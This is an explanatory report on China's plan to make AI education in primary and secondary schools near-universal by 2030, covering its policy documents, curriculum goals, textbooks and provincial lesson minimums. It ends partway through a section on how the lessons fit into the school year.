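# China's plan to make every schoolchild AI-literate by 2030

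## The 2030 target and the documents behind it

China's government has told schools to make lessons about artificial intelligence (AI) close to universal by 2030, from the first year of primary school to the last year of senior high school. Almost 200 million pupils are in these grades. The Ministry of Education set the date in a November 2024 notice. Since then, the ministry and the State Council, China's cabinet, have included the aim in wider plans for AI and for education, and provincial governments have been writing their own plans.

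On 16 November 2026 Reuters published *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, a report by Laurie Chen and Xiuyuan Ning on the plan's progress. Over several weeks they visited schools, interviewed more than a dozen educators, parents and experts, reviewed more than 100 academic papers and government procurement records, and compared the plans that provinces had issued. They found a very large and uneven effort, with little agreement on what AI literacy means or how schools should teach and measure it. The education ministry did not answer their request for comment.

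The Reuters investigation is strongest on what governments have ordered and bought, because reporters can read plans and procurement records in bulk. It is weaker on ordinary lessons. A dozen or so interviews cannot show what a typical class looks like in a system this large, and one of the schools that let the reporters in was Beijing New Talent Academy, a private boarding school that charges $39,000 a year.

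The investigation also covers AI education and the use of AI in schools, which are easy to confuse. AI education means lessons about what AI is, how it works, how to use it and how to judge what it produces. The 2030 target for schools concerns these lessons. Schools also use AI to teach other subjects, mark homework and monitor classrooms. At the Beijing academy, Chen and Ning met a 13-year-old boy who had built more than 200 apps with AI tools, which is a way of learning about AI. In rural Anhui province, they reported on a school whose pupils take core subjects through AI-generated lessons on tablets, which may not teach them about AI.

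### Schools, exams and who pays

Chinese children normally spend six years in primary school, three in junior high school and three in senior high school. The first nine years are compulsory. At the end of junior high, pupils sit the zhongkao, the exam that determines which senior high school they can enter. At the end of senior high, they sit the gaokao, the university entrance exam. Families and teachers organise much of childhood around these two exams, so an untested subject has to compete with tested ones for time.

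The ministry in Beijing sets aims for schools but does not run most of them. The State Council's *教育发展“十五五”规划* (2026), the national education plan for 2026 to 2030, describes the arrangement the cabinet wants to move towards, in which provinces coordinate, counties carry the main responsibility, and cities share the work with counties. National aims are passed down through local plans such as the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *上海市教育发展“十五五”规划* (2026), which covers the same years and lists the national plan among its foundations. The national plan became public on 29 June 2026, and Shanghai had issued its own by 28 July.

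When the education ministry set the 2030 target in *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), it left local governments and schools to fund it. It told local governments to invest more in courses, teacher training and equipment and to seek outside support, and it told schools to find the basic funds in their own budgets. It named no sum and offered no central grant. Rich cities and poor counties therefore have the same target but very different means of meeting it. The ministry was evidently aware of this disparity, since it also told local education departments to give rural and remote schools more help.

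### From one sentence in 2017 to a five-year plan

The 2030 target rests on policy documents, since no statute requires Chinese schools to teach AI. How binding they are depends on who issued them. A State Council plan instructs ministries and provincial governments. A Ministry of Education notice instructs lower-level education departments. A guide from one of the ministry's committees offers officially backed advice. Officials who neglect a plan or a notice answer to their superiors, but parents have no law to cite if their child's school doesn't teach AI.

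The first call for such lessons came in the national AI plan that the State Council issued on 8 July 2017, which Stanford University's DigiChina project translated as *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Most of the plan concerns research, industry, computing infrastructure and military use. In a passage on popular science, the State Council asked for AI-related courses in primary and secondary schools and for a gradual spread of programming lessons. It set no syllabus or deadline for schools. The legal database China Justice Observer, in *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), classes the plan as government policy, valid nationwide. The plan also set 2030 as the year by which China's AI should lead the world, so the date was already in official use when the ministry chose it for schools.

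The education ministry repeated the call in a 2019 directive on information literacy (the ability to find and use information), according to *China to push for AI courses* (2019) by Xinhua, the state news agency. AI was still one item in a broader digital agenda.

*AI education in elementary and secondary schools by 2030*, by the research firm China Policy, calls the education ministry's notice of 18 November 2024 (the 2024 Notice) the first national-level document on the topic. That is accurate if "on the topic" means devoted to it. Beijing and Shanghai had already issued their own guidance. The ministry's general office addressed the Notice to every provincial education department and posted it online on 2 December. It covers six areas of work: curriculum, teaching and evaluation, shared materials, laboratories, teachers, and events such as AI festivals and debates. Much of the wording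 is advisory. The ministry "encouraged" localities to put AI into local curricula and those with the means to recruit specialist teachers, but it set no minimum number of lessons. The 2030 deadline comes at the end of a long paragraph on planning and steady progress.

Two months later the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published *Plan for the Construction of China into an Education Powerhouse* (2025), an outline for education up to 2035. Both bodies outrank the ministry, and later documents on AI in schools cite the plan as their basis.

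On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, spoke at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people. The session was its first on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi spoke mostly about basic research, chips, software and industry. He mentioned schools in a passage on policy support, after intellectual property, tax and government procurement. He called for AI education at every stage of schooling and AI literacy education for the whole of society, saying the purpose was to supply talent.

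Xi uses study sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. The phrase about every stage of schooling has since appeared in one State Council document after another. The Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools* (2025) reports that Xi called AI education fundamental to educational reform at an April 2025 Politburo meeting, but Xinhua's summary of the session contains no such statement.

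On 12 May 2025 a ministry committee on basic education issued two guides. The Curriculum Guide sets goals for AI lessons by school stage. The Use Guide, translated as *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), covers how pupils, teachers and schools may use generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025), a report in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, describes prohibitions for pupils and bans for teachers. Those are strong terms for guides, which carry less authority than the other documents in this sequence. The Use Guide's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say it aims at sensible use of AI in school rather than at raising children's AI literacy. It is therefore mostly about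 teaching with AI, while teaching about AI is the subject of the Curriculum Guide.

The State Council completed *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) on 21 August and published it five days later. The document is a set of opinions, a form the State Council uses to give direction to ministries and provinces, and it covers almost the whole economy. In a passage on people's livelihoods, the State Council asked for AI in every part of teaching, with "smart learning partners" and virtual teachers. In a separate passage on talent, it asked for AI education at all academic levels. It set targets for the adoption of new smart devices and AI agents, at more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but set no numerical target for AI education.

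At a national work conference in January 2026, the ministry listed speeding up the provision of general AI education at all stages among the year's tasks, as Deng reported in *2026,这些教育工作关乎你我* (2026). On 2 April, the education ministry and the bodies responsible for economic planning, industry, science and data issued the detailed plan, the *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026), which the ministry posted on 10 April. The government's index lists the Chinese text, *“人工智能+教育”行动计划* (2026), as a notice, the same kind of document as the one from 2024, though four more national bodies issued the 2026 plan.

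The 2026 Action Plan also makes the clearest official distinction between AI education and AI in teaching. Its second part covers learning about AI, for pupils, university students, vocational students, teachers and the general public. Its third part covers AI as a tool: learning companions, lesson preparation, automatic marking, exam supervision and the analysis of classroom behaviour. The five bodies asked for AI courses in schools to be offered in full, in sufficient quantity and to a good standard. They let localities decide how many class hours (timetabled lessons, usually of 40 to 45 minutes) each stage should have, and told localities and schools to write implementation plans suited to their circumstances.

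The most senior recent document is the State Council's education plan for 2026 to 2030, dated 22 June 2026. It contains 23 main tasks in five areas, as Xinhua's *China pledges to build strong educational system in 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) reported on the day of publication. The fifth task, on pupils' abilities, includes one sentence on AI education, between a sentence on science education and one on campus culture and reading. In it, the State Council calls for AI education at all stages, higher AI literacy among pupils, and a stronger ability to raise and solve problems. A separate section later in the plan covers AI as a tool for teaching, exams and administration. Xinhua's English summary does not mention AI lessons, which suggests that they are a small part of a plan that also covers a changing school-age population, university expansion and teachers' pay.

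### Why Beijing wants it

The 2024 Notice opens with the ministry's reasons. The ministry wants to bring up young people with the potential to innovate, and to build a "talent reserve" that will help develop "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology rather than from more labour and capital. The Use Guide similarly ties classroom use of generative AI to self-reliance in science and technology, and to the efficiency of what it calls the national innovation system.

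Chen and Ning attribute the plan to rivalry with the United States. They write that China regards AI as central to its economic future and its technological contest with the US, and hopes that early exposure will produce the home-grown innovation needed for breakthroughs. Neither the 2024 Notice nor Xinhua's account of Xi's speech names the United States, but Chen and Ning's reading is fair, since Xi spoke of winning "superiority in the field of AI", facing disparities head-on, and mastering high-end chips and basic software at home. China also wants influence abroad. The State Council lists AI education among the fields in which China should share its standards and solutions with other countries.

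Chen and Ning contrast China's effort with that of the US. They cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index to report that the US relies on decentralised, nonbinding guidance and has no dedicated funding. China's effort is more coordinated, since nearly half of its provinces and municipalities have issued plans that the reporters describe as binding. The two countries differ less on funding than the comparison suggests, because Beijing set its own target without a central budget.

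The stated reasons for the plan support different aims. A talent reserve needs a modest number of very able young people, and the ministry wrote of discovering and cultivating outstanding AI talent. Universal lessons serve everyone else. Liu Wei, headmaster of the Beijing academy, told Chen and Ning that only a small minority of his pupils would become AI scientists or engineers, and that for the rest AI should be an everyday tool for learning and creating. If that is true at a school with robots and flight simulators, it will be even more true in a county town. China Daily gave the 2026 Action Plan's objective as equal access to AI learning opportunities for all citizens, which is a very different aim from finding future engineers. China could fill its talent reserve from a few hundred strong schools and still leave most children with poor lessons. It could also give every child decent lessons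 without producing any more researchers.

### What the target promises

China wants every schoolchild to be literate in AI by 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *China’s AI education push*, a summary of the Reuters investigation for the technology site The Next Web. Chen and Ning similarly wrote that Beijing wants AI literacy to be universal among schoolchildren by that year.

The official target is more modest than universal AI literacy. In the 2024 Notice, the ministry pledged to "basically universalize AI education in primary and secondary schools" by 2030, which commits schools to teaching AI but does not require that pupils become AI-literate. The word "basically" also allows for exceptions. The ministry did not say what share of schools or pupils would be enough, so a province could leave some of its schools without lessons and still report success.

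In the 2026 Action Plan, the five bodies included literacy in the 2030 goal, writing that China will by then have formed "a long-term mechanism for cultivating AI literacy among all people". Such a mechanism consists of arrangements like courses, materials, trained teachers and public programmes, and it can run well while many people remain poorly informed. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026), also describes the 2030 aim in terms of what the state will offer, which is an AI education system that spans all levels of schooling.

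The headline has some basis. Xi asked for AI literacy education for all of society, and both the Action Plan and the State Council's education plan call for raising pupils' AI literacy. But nobody has set a level that a 12-year-old or an 18-year-old must reach, and none of these documents commits the government to bringing every pupil up to a tested standard.

The omission looks less like an accident of official style when compared with the surrounding text. The State Council's education plan tells schools to give pupils at least two hours of physical activity a day and aims for every pupil to master at least one sporting skill. The sentence on AI, in the next task, sets no numerical target for what each child should achieve. The 2026 Action Plan orders standards for teachers' AI literacy and encourages large-scale assessment of teachers, but it orders no equivalent for pupils.

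A school could meet the 2030 target in the 2024 Notice and still fall short of the headline goal of making every pupil AI-literate. A rural junior high school, for example, might give every class its AI lessons, perhaps by video from the state's online platform, while its pupils leave unable to explain why a chatbot sometimes invents facts. If China announced that it had reached its goal, outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether such schools were more common than ones whose pupils had become AI-literate.

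The two readings also call for different evidence. Provision is fairly easy to check from how many schools offer the lessons, for how many class hours, in which grades, and with what teachers. Literacy requires a measure of what pupils know and can do, and Chen and Ning found that China has no standard one. The ministry came closest to asking for one in the 2024 Notice, when it proposed to "explore" adding AI literacy to the national monitoring of quality in compulsory education. It gave a firmer instruction to local education departments, which must regularly assess how well schools are carrying out AI education. Because those departments are also responsible for delivering it, they have much more reason to report that the lessons are taking place than to find out what the children have learned from them.

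## What pupils are meant to learn at each age

China has no standard measure of AI literacy, but the Curriculum Guide, published in May 2025, describes what pupils should learn. Schools had little guidance before then. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2023), from East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum Guidelines for Primary and Secondary Schools* that the lack of a common standard was causing difficulties over course aims, textbooks and assessment. They drew up their own guidelines. In the 2024 Notice, China's Ministry of Education described the goal for each age group in a single line. The youngest primary pupils should experience AI, older primary and junior high pupils should understand and apply it, and senior high pupils should create projects and explore advanced uses.

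### Four strands at three stages

The ministry committee's Guide divides its goals into four strands: cognition (what pupils know), skills, thinking and values. The table condenses an English summary by the Australian Department of Education.

| Strand | Primary | Junior high | Senior high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Try out smart devices; meet speech and image recognition | Learn the basics of machine learning and how data and algorithms interact | Understand generative AI and its effects on society, including in smart cities and national security |
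| Skills | Use simple tools and visual programming; practise handling data | Apply AI to real problems in projects; build simple agents | Build simple models; use smart tools in projects that cross subjects |
| Thinking | Reason logically, break tasks into parts, compare AI with people | Analyse a need, match a technology to it, judge the result | Connect technical principles, system design and social effects |
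| Values | Recognise AI's strategic role in innovation; judge the risk of misinformation | Almost the same as for primary | Study "AI sovereignty" in national strategy; weigh innovation against ethical risks |

Visual programming means building a program by snapping together blocks on a screen. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task in several steps.

The institute AI-SLI quotes some of the Guide's Chinese wording in its 2026 blue book on AI education worldwide. Junior high pupils should organise data for a project and learn the basic workflow of machine learning and the idea of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Senior high pupils should build algorithmic models and use agent tools on problems that span several subjects. AI-SLI drafted the book with generative AI, which is a reason for caution, but its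 quotation on primary pupils agrees with Xinhua's *China advances AI curriculum to cover full basic education* (2025), published the day after the Guide came out, in mentioning speech recognition and image classification.

The table's entry for primary pupils' values goals may be a copying error. The Australian summary gives nearly identical values goals for primary and junior high pupils, although every other strand becomes harder with age. Xinhua mentions misinformation in AI output only at junior high, where it fits better. The primary entry is therefore weak evidence that China wants seven-year-olds to consider the strategic role of AI.

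Primary teachers can still introduce the problem of unreliable output. Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) describes Lu Yuxiao, an English teacher in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, whose image generator mistook a human character named Kitty for a cat. Lu used the mistake to explain the limits of what a machine understands, which her pupils could follow without knowing how to program.

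The Guide also divides the ages differently from the 2024 Notice. In the Notice, the ministry grouped older primary pupils with junior high pupils, as children ready to understand and apply AI. In the Guide, the committee treats primary school as one stage, with the main task of arousing interest. Sixth-grade teachers therefore have to choose between the Notice, which groups their pupils with 13-year-olds, and the Guide, which groups them with six-year-olds.

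According to China Policy's *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*, the committee wants AI education linked to information technology, science and practical-activity courses rather than confined to a separate subject. It wants the teaching to use projects, case studies and interactive exercises. Wang Le, who teaches computer skills at a public primary school in Beijing, told Michigan Public (2026) that the ministry requires AI courses to be part of the information technology curriculum.

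Projects may be the harder part to deliver. In *计算思维导向的小学人工智能项目式学习模式研究* (2026), a study of project-based AI lessons in primary school, Cui, Huang and colleagues argue that current teaching spreads knowledge about AI but pays too little attention to what children can do with it. Pupils in the study worked on a robot that follows a line, and they scored higher on collaboration, problem-solving and critical thinking after the course than before it. However, children may improve over a term for other reasons.

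### One topic at three ages

People's Daily describes the design as a "spiral curriculum", in which pupils are meant to return to topics such as image recognition at greater depth as they grow older.

Ritan Middle School in Beijing teaches AI in its primary and senior high classes. *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* (Huang and Li, 2025), a report on the capital's new AI lessons, describes fifth-graders there pulling faces at a camera while a program labelled them happy, surprised or angry. The children learned that a machine can sort pictures, but did not need to know how the program worked. Their teacher also talked to them about using AI safely.

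Junior high pupils are supposed to learn where the labels come from. Beijing has them try training a model by giving a program labelled examples, from which it learns to tell one group from another. They can then see that a program trained on a poor set of pictures works badly.

Ritan's senior high pupils start with the principles of image-recognition algorithms and then try to build programs, such as one that registers attendance by scanning faces. Their teacher, Wang Yuying, said the school might use some of them. An attendance program also involves the other strands, because pupils have to decide how certain a match must be before someone is marked present, and a good teacher will ask who keeps the pictures and whether a paper register would be enough.

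The later stages depend on pupils having completed the earlier ones. Most pupils now in senior high started school before these lessons existed, so they arrive without the primary and junior high work. Their teachers must either begin with the basics or teach model-building to pupils who have never seen a training set. This problem should shrink each year, but only where primary schools teach AI.

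### A lesson with 20 pictures

The lesson below is an illustration with invented numbers, but its method, called nearest neighbour, comes from Chinese teaching materials. Pupils work through it by hand in a series from East China Normal University Press, according to Xiong's analysis of the series, *Teaching an Entire Generation AI*.

Suppose a junior high class wants a program that tells cats from dogs. The pupils collect and label ten pictures of each, then score every picture from 0 to 10 for how pointed the ears are and how much green is in the background. The cats score about 9 for ears and the dogs about 4. The pupils happened to photograph the cats indoors and the dogs in a park, so the cats score about 1 for green and the dogs about 8.

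To classify a new picture, the program looks for the labelled picture with the most similar scores and copies its label. It measures similarity as a distance, which it calculates by squaring the difference in each of the two scores, adding the squares and taking the square root. If pupils test the program on the 20 pictures it already has, it gets all of them right, because the nearest match to each picture is the picture itself. That result doesn't show how well the program classifies new pictures, so the class has set aside ten others for testing, five of cats and five of dogs.

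The program gets seven of the ten right. The pupils lay out the three failures and find two cats in a park and one dog on a sofa. One of the cats scores 9 for ears and 8 for green. The nearest labelled cat, at 9 and 1, is 7 away, but the nearest labelled dog, at 4 and 8, is only 5 away, so the program answers "dog". It has been sorting backgrounds as much as animals, and the pupils could not tell from the 70% score that it failed on every animal in an unusual place.

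The class then swaps four indoor cats for cats in the park, and four park dogs for dogs indoors. One of the new cats scores 8 for ears and 7 for green. It differs from the misjudged cat by 1 on each score, so the distance between them is the square root of 2, or about 1.4, and the program now correctly labels the misjudged cat. To test whether the program has improved in general, the pupils need ten fresh pictures, because they used the old ones to decide what to fix. Even then the test is rough, because each picture changes the score by ten percentage points.

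A 13-year-old can do all of this with squared paper and a calculator. It covers the junior high goal on data and algorithms quite fully, and it leads to the harder question of what happens when a face-recognition system is trained mostly on pictures of one group of people.

### What the textbooks contain

The East China Normal University Press series has seven volumes in three tiers, from primary school to university. The first tier, for primary and secondary pupils, uses a self-driving car to explain AI. It covers how pixels make up a picture, how a computer turns sound into numbers, and a five-step routine for recognition tasks: take the input, clean it up, extract its features, match them and give an output. Children play a drawing-and-guessing game and match lines of traditional couplets. They also train models on a graphical platform without writing code, and debate who is to blame when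 a self-driving car crashes.

The second tier, for older secondary pupils and undergraduates, is far more technical. Readers work out by hand how simple algorithms sort and group data. They then study neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units whose connections adjust during training, and the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In the last volume, for senior high and above, they write Python code using PyTorch, a professional toolkit. They build one program that classifies pictures of flowers and another that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. They also make a deepfake, a realistic fake recording or image, and then discuss privacy, bias and misinformation.

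The series fits the Guide well in the early years. The graphical platform, games and debates cover most of what the committee wants from younger pupils, and the five-step routine is a decent introduction to how data and algorithms interact. By senior high, the series goes well beyond the Guide, which mentions only simple models. Pupils would already need to know how to program to do the flower project as written. The series also seems to include little on agents, which the committee wants junior high pupils to build. Xiong's detailed outline does not mention them, although an outline can leave out a chapter.

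Beijing has produced shorter local materials. The first batch contained 160 lesson packs for all school stages, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and an activity sheet, according to Huang and Li. A pack with a ready-made video is easier for an inexperienced teacher to use than a textbook on neural networks. The Australian Department of Education reports that the city's plan has three areas: understanding AI, applying it, and ethics and social responsibility. These cover the Guide's cognition, skills and values strands, but the plan has no separate area for the thinking strand.

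Some lessons reported as AI education teach another subject. In Beijing's Pinggu district, Huang and Li saw primary pupils type sentences from a story about a naughty kitten into an image generator, which drew the scene. One child said the class had become more interested in the lesson. The exercise may have helped with reading, but pupils could finish it without learning how the generator works or when it goes wrong.

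The most detailed national list of content is an appendix to *教AI案例征集指南* (2026), a call to schoolteachers for model AI lessons that circulated in April, with templates from the education ministry's centre for educational technology. Of its 25 topics, 13 are about how to build AI systems, including overfitting (when a program memorises its examples and then fails on new ones) and splitting data into training and test sets. The list does not assign topics to ages, as a curriculum normally would, so teachers have to decide for themselves whether a ten-year-old should learn about decision trees.

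### Ethics and national strategy

The values strand has two rather different aims. The first is that pupils should learn to spot misinformation, think about ethical risks and act responsibly. The second is that they should recognise AI's strategic value to the country, and in senior high they should study AI sovereignty, a country's ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. The second aim also appears in the cognition strand, where senior high pupils are to gain "strategic awareness" of generative AI in areas such as national security.

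The two aims are compatible up to a point. Reliance on foreign chips and models is a real issue that pupils in many countries might usefully discuss. But lessons on misinformation train pupils to doubt what they are told, while lessons on national strategy can easily encourage them to approve of that strategy. For example, smart cities use cameras and data on residents to manage traffic and policing. A class could present them as a Chinese achievement or as a hard problem of privacy, though the phrase "strategic awareness" suggests the first.

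Teaching materials put less weight on national strategy than the Guide does. Xiong's outline of the East China Normal University Press series mentions bias, privacy, deepfakes and responsibility for accidents, but not sovereignty. The ethics topics in *教AI案例征集指南* include opaque algorithms, job losses, the digital divide and dependence on technology, but not sovereignty or national security. Its marking scheme does require the teaching goals, worth 10 points out of 100, to promote "core socialist values", a requirement that teachers in China meet in every subject. Pupils' ethics lessons may therefore be more like those in other countries than the Guide's wording suggests, though a list of topics doesn't show what teachers say about them.

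### The UNESCO and American designs

UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, published a competency framework for students in 2024. According to AI-SLI, it has four dimensions: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Each contains three competencies, and pupils progress through three levels, from understanding to applying to creating. *中小学如何开好人工智能课程* (Mu, Xie and Hu, 2026), a Chinese article on how schools should run AI courses, describes the framework as detailed guidance for countries designing their own.

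AI-SLI describes the Guide's structure as very similar to UNESCO's. This is right for the technical content, since both take pupils from basic ideas to building something, but less convincing for values. Two of UNESCO's four dimensions, containing half of its competencies, cover people's control over AI and the ethics of using it, while the Guide puts these topics in one strand with national strategy. UNESCO also wants pupils to assert their own agency and question automated decisions. The committee's nearest equivalent is critical thinking, which it applies mainly to the quality of AI output. Some of this difference comes from the two bodies' roles, since UNESCO serves nearly 200 member states and has no national strategy to teach.

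The American "five big ideas" come from AI4K12, an initiative to write national guidelines for US schools. *Artificial Intelligence Thinking in K-12* (Touretzky and Gardner-McCune, 2021) lists them as perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. This means that computers sense the world, store and reason about information, learn from data, interact with people, and change society. The guidelines cover four age bands and separate the youngest children from those in grades 3 to 5, while the Guide groups them together.

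The big ideas in the American scheme are topics for a teacher to explain, while the Guide's strands describe what a pupil should gain from the explanation. For example, the lesson with 20 pictures belongs under perception and learning in the American scheme, and under cognition, skills and thinking in the Chinese one. The American scheme is probably more useful for planning a term's lessons, but it covers national purpose less, and only one of its five ideas concerns society.

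The American scheme reached Chinese teaching before the Guide existed. *美国 K-12 阶段人工智能课程大概念与课例设计解读* (欧阳, 王 and 汪, 2022) analysed sample lessons built on the five ideas and recommended that China use activities without computers to explain basic concepts, share lessons with other subjects, and move gradually from single topics to combined ones. Pupils using the East China Normal University Press textbooks work towards goals set in Beijing, but the five core concepts that the books draw from the self-driving car are the same five American ideas in a different order.

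### Broad goals and changing technology

Reuters calls China's guidelines "broad" in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, and the senior high goals fit that description. Pupils could meet the "simple model" goal with a picture-sorter made in ten minutes on a graphical platform or a neural network that takes a month to code. Strategic awareness is even vaguer, because nobody has described how to tell whether a pupil lacks it.

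The goals may also go out of date. The committee wants primary pupils to practise visual programming, the usual first step in learning to code, which many Chinese families already pay for. Wang Hansen, an eighth-grader from Jiangsu province who reached the finals of a national AI contest, began with the block-based language Scratch in second grade, moved to Python in fifth and took up C++ in middle school, according to Xinhua's *Chinese youth learning to think with AI* (2026). The Beijing academy that Reuters visited uses posters to tell pupils they can create a virtual world in five minutes by "vibe coding", or describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Pupils who can do that have less reason to spend years learning the rules of programming languages.

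Pupils still need to know what to ask for and whether the result works. The committee's thinking strand covers this through its goals of breaking a task into parts, matching a technology to a need and judging the outcome. These skills should stay useful as tools change. Zheng Qinhua, an education professor at Beijing Normal University, told China Daily that many popular commercial "AI programming courses" for children do not fully match the aims of general AI education. If he is right, families who treat coding classes as AI education are paying for the part most likely to be automated.

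Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026), an introductory book for students and the public, states at the start that its principles should hold for some years but that its models, products and figures will go out of date. An AI model wrote the text in September 2026 and a professor approved it. The university keeps a web page for current developments. Printed school textbooks have no such page, and the film-review project in the East China Normal University Press series uses a recurrent neural network, a design that transformers have largely replaced in language software.

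Broad goals let officials change the content of lessons without rewriting the Guide. The April 2026 topic list already includes agents, vibe coding and world models (AI systems that simulate how surroundings change). The disadvantage for teachers is that the goals stay valid for years but don't specify what to teach in a given lesson.

In the 2026 Action Plan, China's Ministry of Education and the four other national bodies promised to keep improving the Guide but gave no timetable. In July 2026, AI-SLI's blue book still relied on the 2025 edition, and Liang (2026), in *From primary to high schools, students showcase AI-powered projects*, referred to the guidelines of May 2025. The five bodies also told local authorities to write their own course guides, with goals and content for each stage, so the provinces are left to supply much of the detail missing from the national document.

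## How provinces turn the target into lessons

Schools in Beijing must give every pupil at least eight AI lessons a year. The city set that number itself because China's Ministry of Education leaves class hours to localities. How much a child learns about AI therefore depends on the province, and often on the city and the school.

Local authorities also set some of their own content. Hangzhou splits the Curriculum Guide's single primary stage into three, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Hangzhou to roll out AI general education* (2025). First- and second-graders learn to recognise AI in their school. Third- and fourth-graders use AI tools to gather material and make simple projects. Fifth- and sixth-graders study the basic structure of decision trees and neural networks, which is much harder than anything in the Guide's primary stage.

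### From the ministry to the timetable

An order to teach AI normally passes from the ministry to a province or province-level city, then to a district or county, and finally to the school. But Shanghai's action plan for AI in schools, the Shanghai Municipal Education Commission's *上海市推进实施人工智能赋能基础教育高质量发展的行动方案（2024-2026 年）* (2024), dates from 23 September 2024, eight weeks before the ministry's 2024 Notice. The Commission told district education bureaus to carry out the plan and attached trial teaching requirements with a minimum number of lessons. On 22 November, Shanghai's Putuo District Education Bureau followed with its own plan, *普陀区推进人工智能赋能教育的实施方案（2024-2026年）* (2024), and told every institution under the bureau to carry it out.

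Officials enforce these plans mainly through inspections. The Shanghai Commission made AI education part of school inspections and ratings, and told city and district officials to check regularly how schools teach the courses. It also offered rewards, including a separate AI category in teaching awards and better promotion prospects for teachers who contribute a lot. It named no penalty for a school that teaches too few lessons. A head teacher who ignores the minimum risks a poor inspection only if the inspector checks the timetable closely.

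Schools have some freedom over that timetable. Under the Guangdong Provincial Department of Education's *广东省义务教育阶段课程实施办法（2024年版）* (2024), the southern province's rules for compulsory schooling, schools decide how many lessons a week each subject gets and how long a lesson lasts, as long as the total weekly time stays the same. Each county writes detailed curriculum rules and files them with the level above. Each school writes its own teaching plan and files that too, and inspectors judge the school partly against it.

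*Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* reports that "nearly half" of provinces have binding plans. Mainland China has 31 province-level governments, so that means at most 15 by November 2026, about four years before the deadline. The plans Reuters reviewed also cover AI as a tool, including classroom analysis in Guizhou and Yunnan, so a province can have a binding plan that contains little about AI lessons.

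A plan doesn't have to set a minimum number of lessons either. Gansu, a poorer province in the north-west, issued a plan for 2025 to 2030. People's Daily reported that schools will teach AI within information technology, science, practical activities and labour classes, and that Gansu will develop 30 model bases for AI education, but its report mentioned no number of lessons. Gansu also intends to include AI literacy in entrance exams, which may influence schools more than a minimum would.

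### The minimums

The table compares five places. Shanghai's figures come from the Commission's plan, and Guangzhou's from its Municipal Education Bureau's measures for 2025 to 2027, *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施（2025-2027年）*. Beijing's minimum comes from Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025), and Guangdong's from a summary by the Australian Department of Education. The last column gives the total number of lessons for one child over the nine years of compulsory schooling, assuming 35 teaching weeks a year.

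| Place | Minimum in class hours | Total, grades 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 8 a year in every grade | 72 |
| Hangzhou | 10 a year in every grade | 90 |
| Guangdong province | 6 a year in grades 1 to 4; 10 a year in grades 5 to 9; one every two weeks in grades 10 and 11 | 74 |
| Guangzhou, capital of Guangdong | 3 a term in grades 1 and 2; one every two weeks in grades 3 to 8; one cross-subject exercise a term in grades 10 and 11 | About 117 |
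| Shanghai | 30 a year in grades 4 and 7 only | 60 |

Sources differ on how much AI teaching Guangdong requires in junior high. Zheng's *Guangdong launches AI education from early age* (2025) and the Australian summary both give ten hours a year. Shenzhen Daily's *Guangdong launches comprehensive plan for AI education in schools* (2025) gives one lesson every two weeks, or about 17 a year. Li's *Guangdong unveils new pilot documents to foster AI-powered education* gives the same rate for grades 7 and 8 but mentions no minimum for grade 9. The nine-year total would be about 95 lessons using Shenzhen Daily's figures and 79 using Li's.

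Li's version best matches Guangzhou's own rule, which also sets one lesson every two weeks in grades 7 and 8 and none in grade 9, when pupils prepare for the zhongkao. All the accounts agree on grades 1 to 6.

The Commission ordered Shanghai schools to teach a local course called "AI Basics" in grades 4 and 7, with one class hour a week and at least 30 in each of the two grades. For senior high schools, it asked for more AI content in existing technology courses but gave no number of hours. Reuters reported that Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of AI teaching a year "per grade", which makes the requirement sound much larger than it is. In the Chinese text, "each grade" refers only to grades 4 and 7.

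A standard class hour is 40 minutes in primary school and 45 in junior high, so Shanghai's 30 class hours come to 20 clock hours in grade 4 and 22.5 in grade 7. A child there is therefore guaranteed 42.5 hours of AI lessons in nine years. Thirty clock hours in every grade would come to 270, more than six times as many.

Of the five, Shanghai has the highest minimum for a single year but the lowest total. Meeting every week allows a class to finish a proper project. Under the national Guide, however, pupils should return to the same topics as they grow older, and Shanghai guarantees the course in only two grades, three years apart. Pupils already in eighth grade when the course began in autumn 2024 missed both.

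### How much of the school year this takes

AI lessons have to fit into a fixed amount of school time. According to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *义务教育信息科技课程标准(2022年版)* (2022), the national standard for IT lessons, the ministry's new curriculum scheme kept the total for nine years of compulsory schooling at 9,522 class hours. Guangdong's rules divide that total into 910 hours a year in grades 1 and 2, 1,050 in grades 3 to 6, 1,190 in grades 7 and 8, and 1,122 in grade 9.

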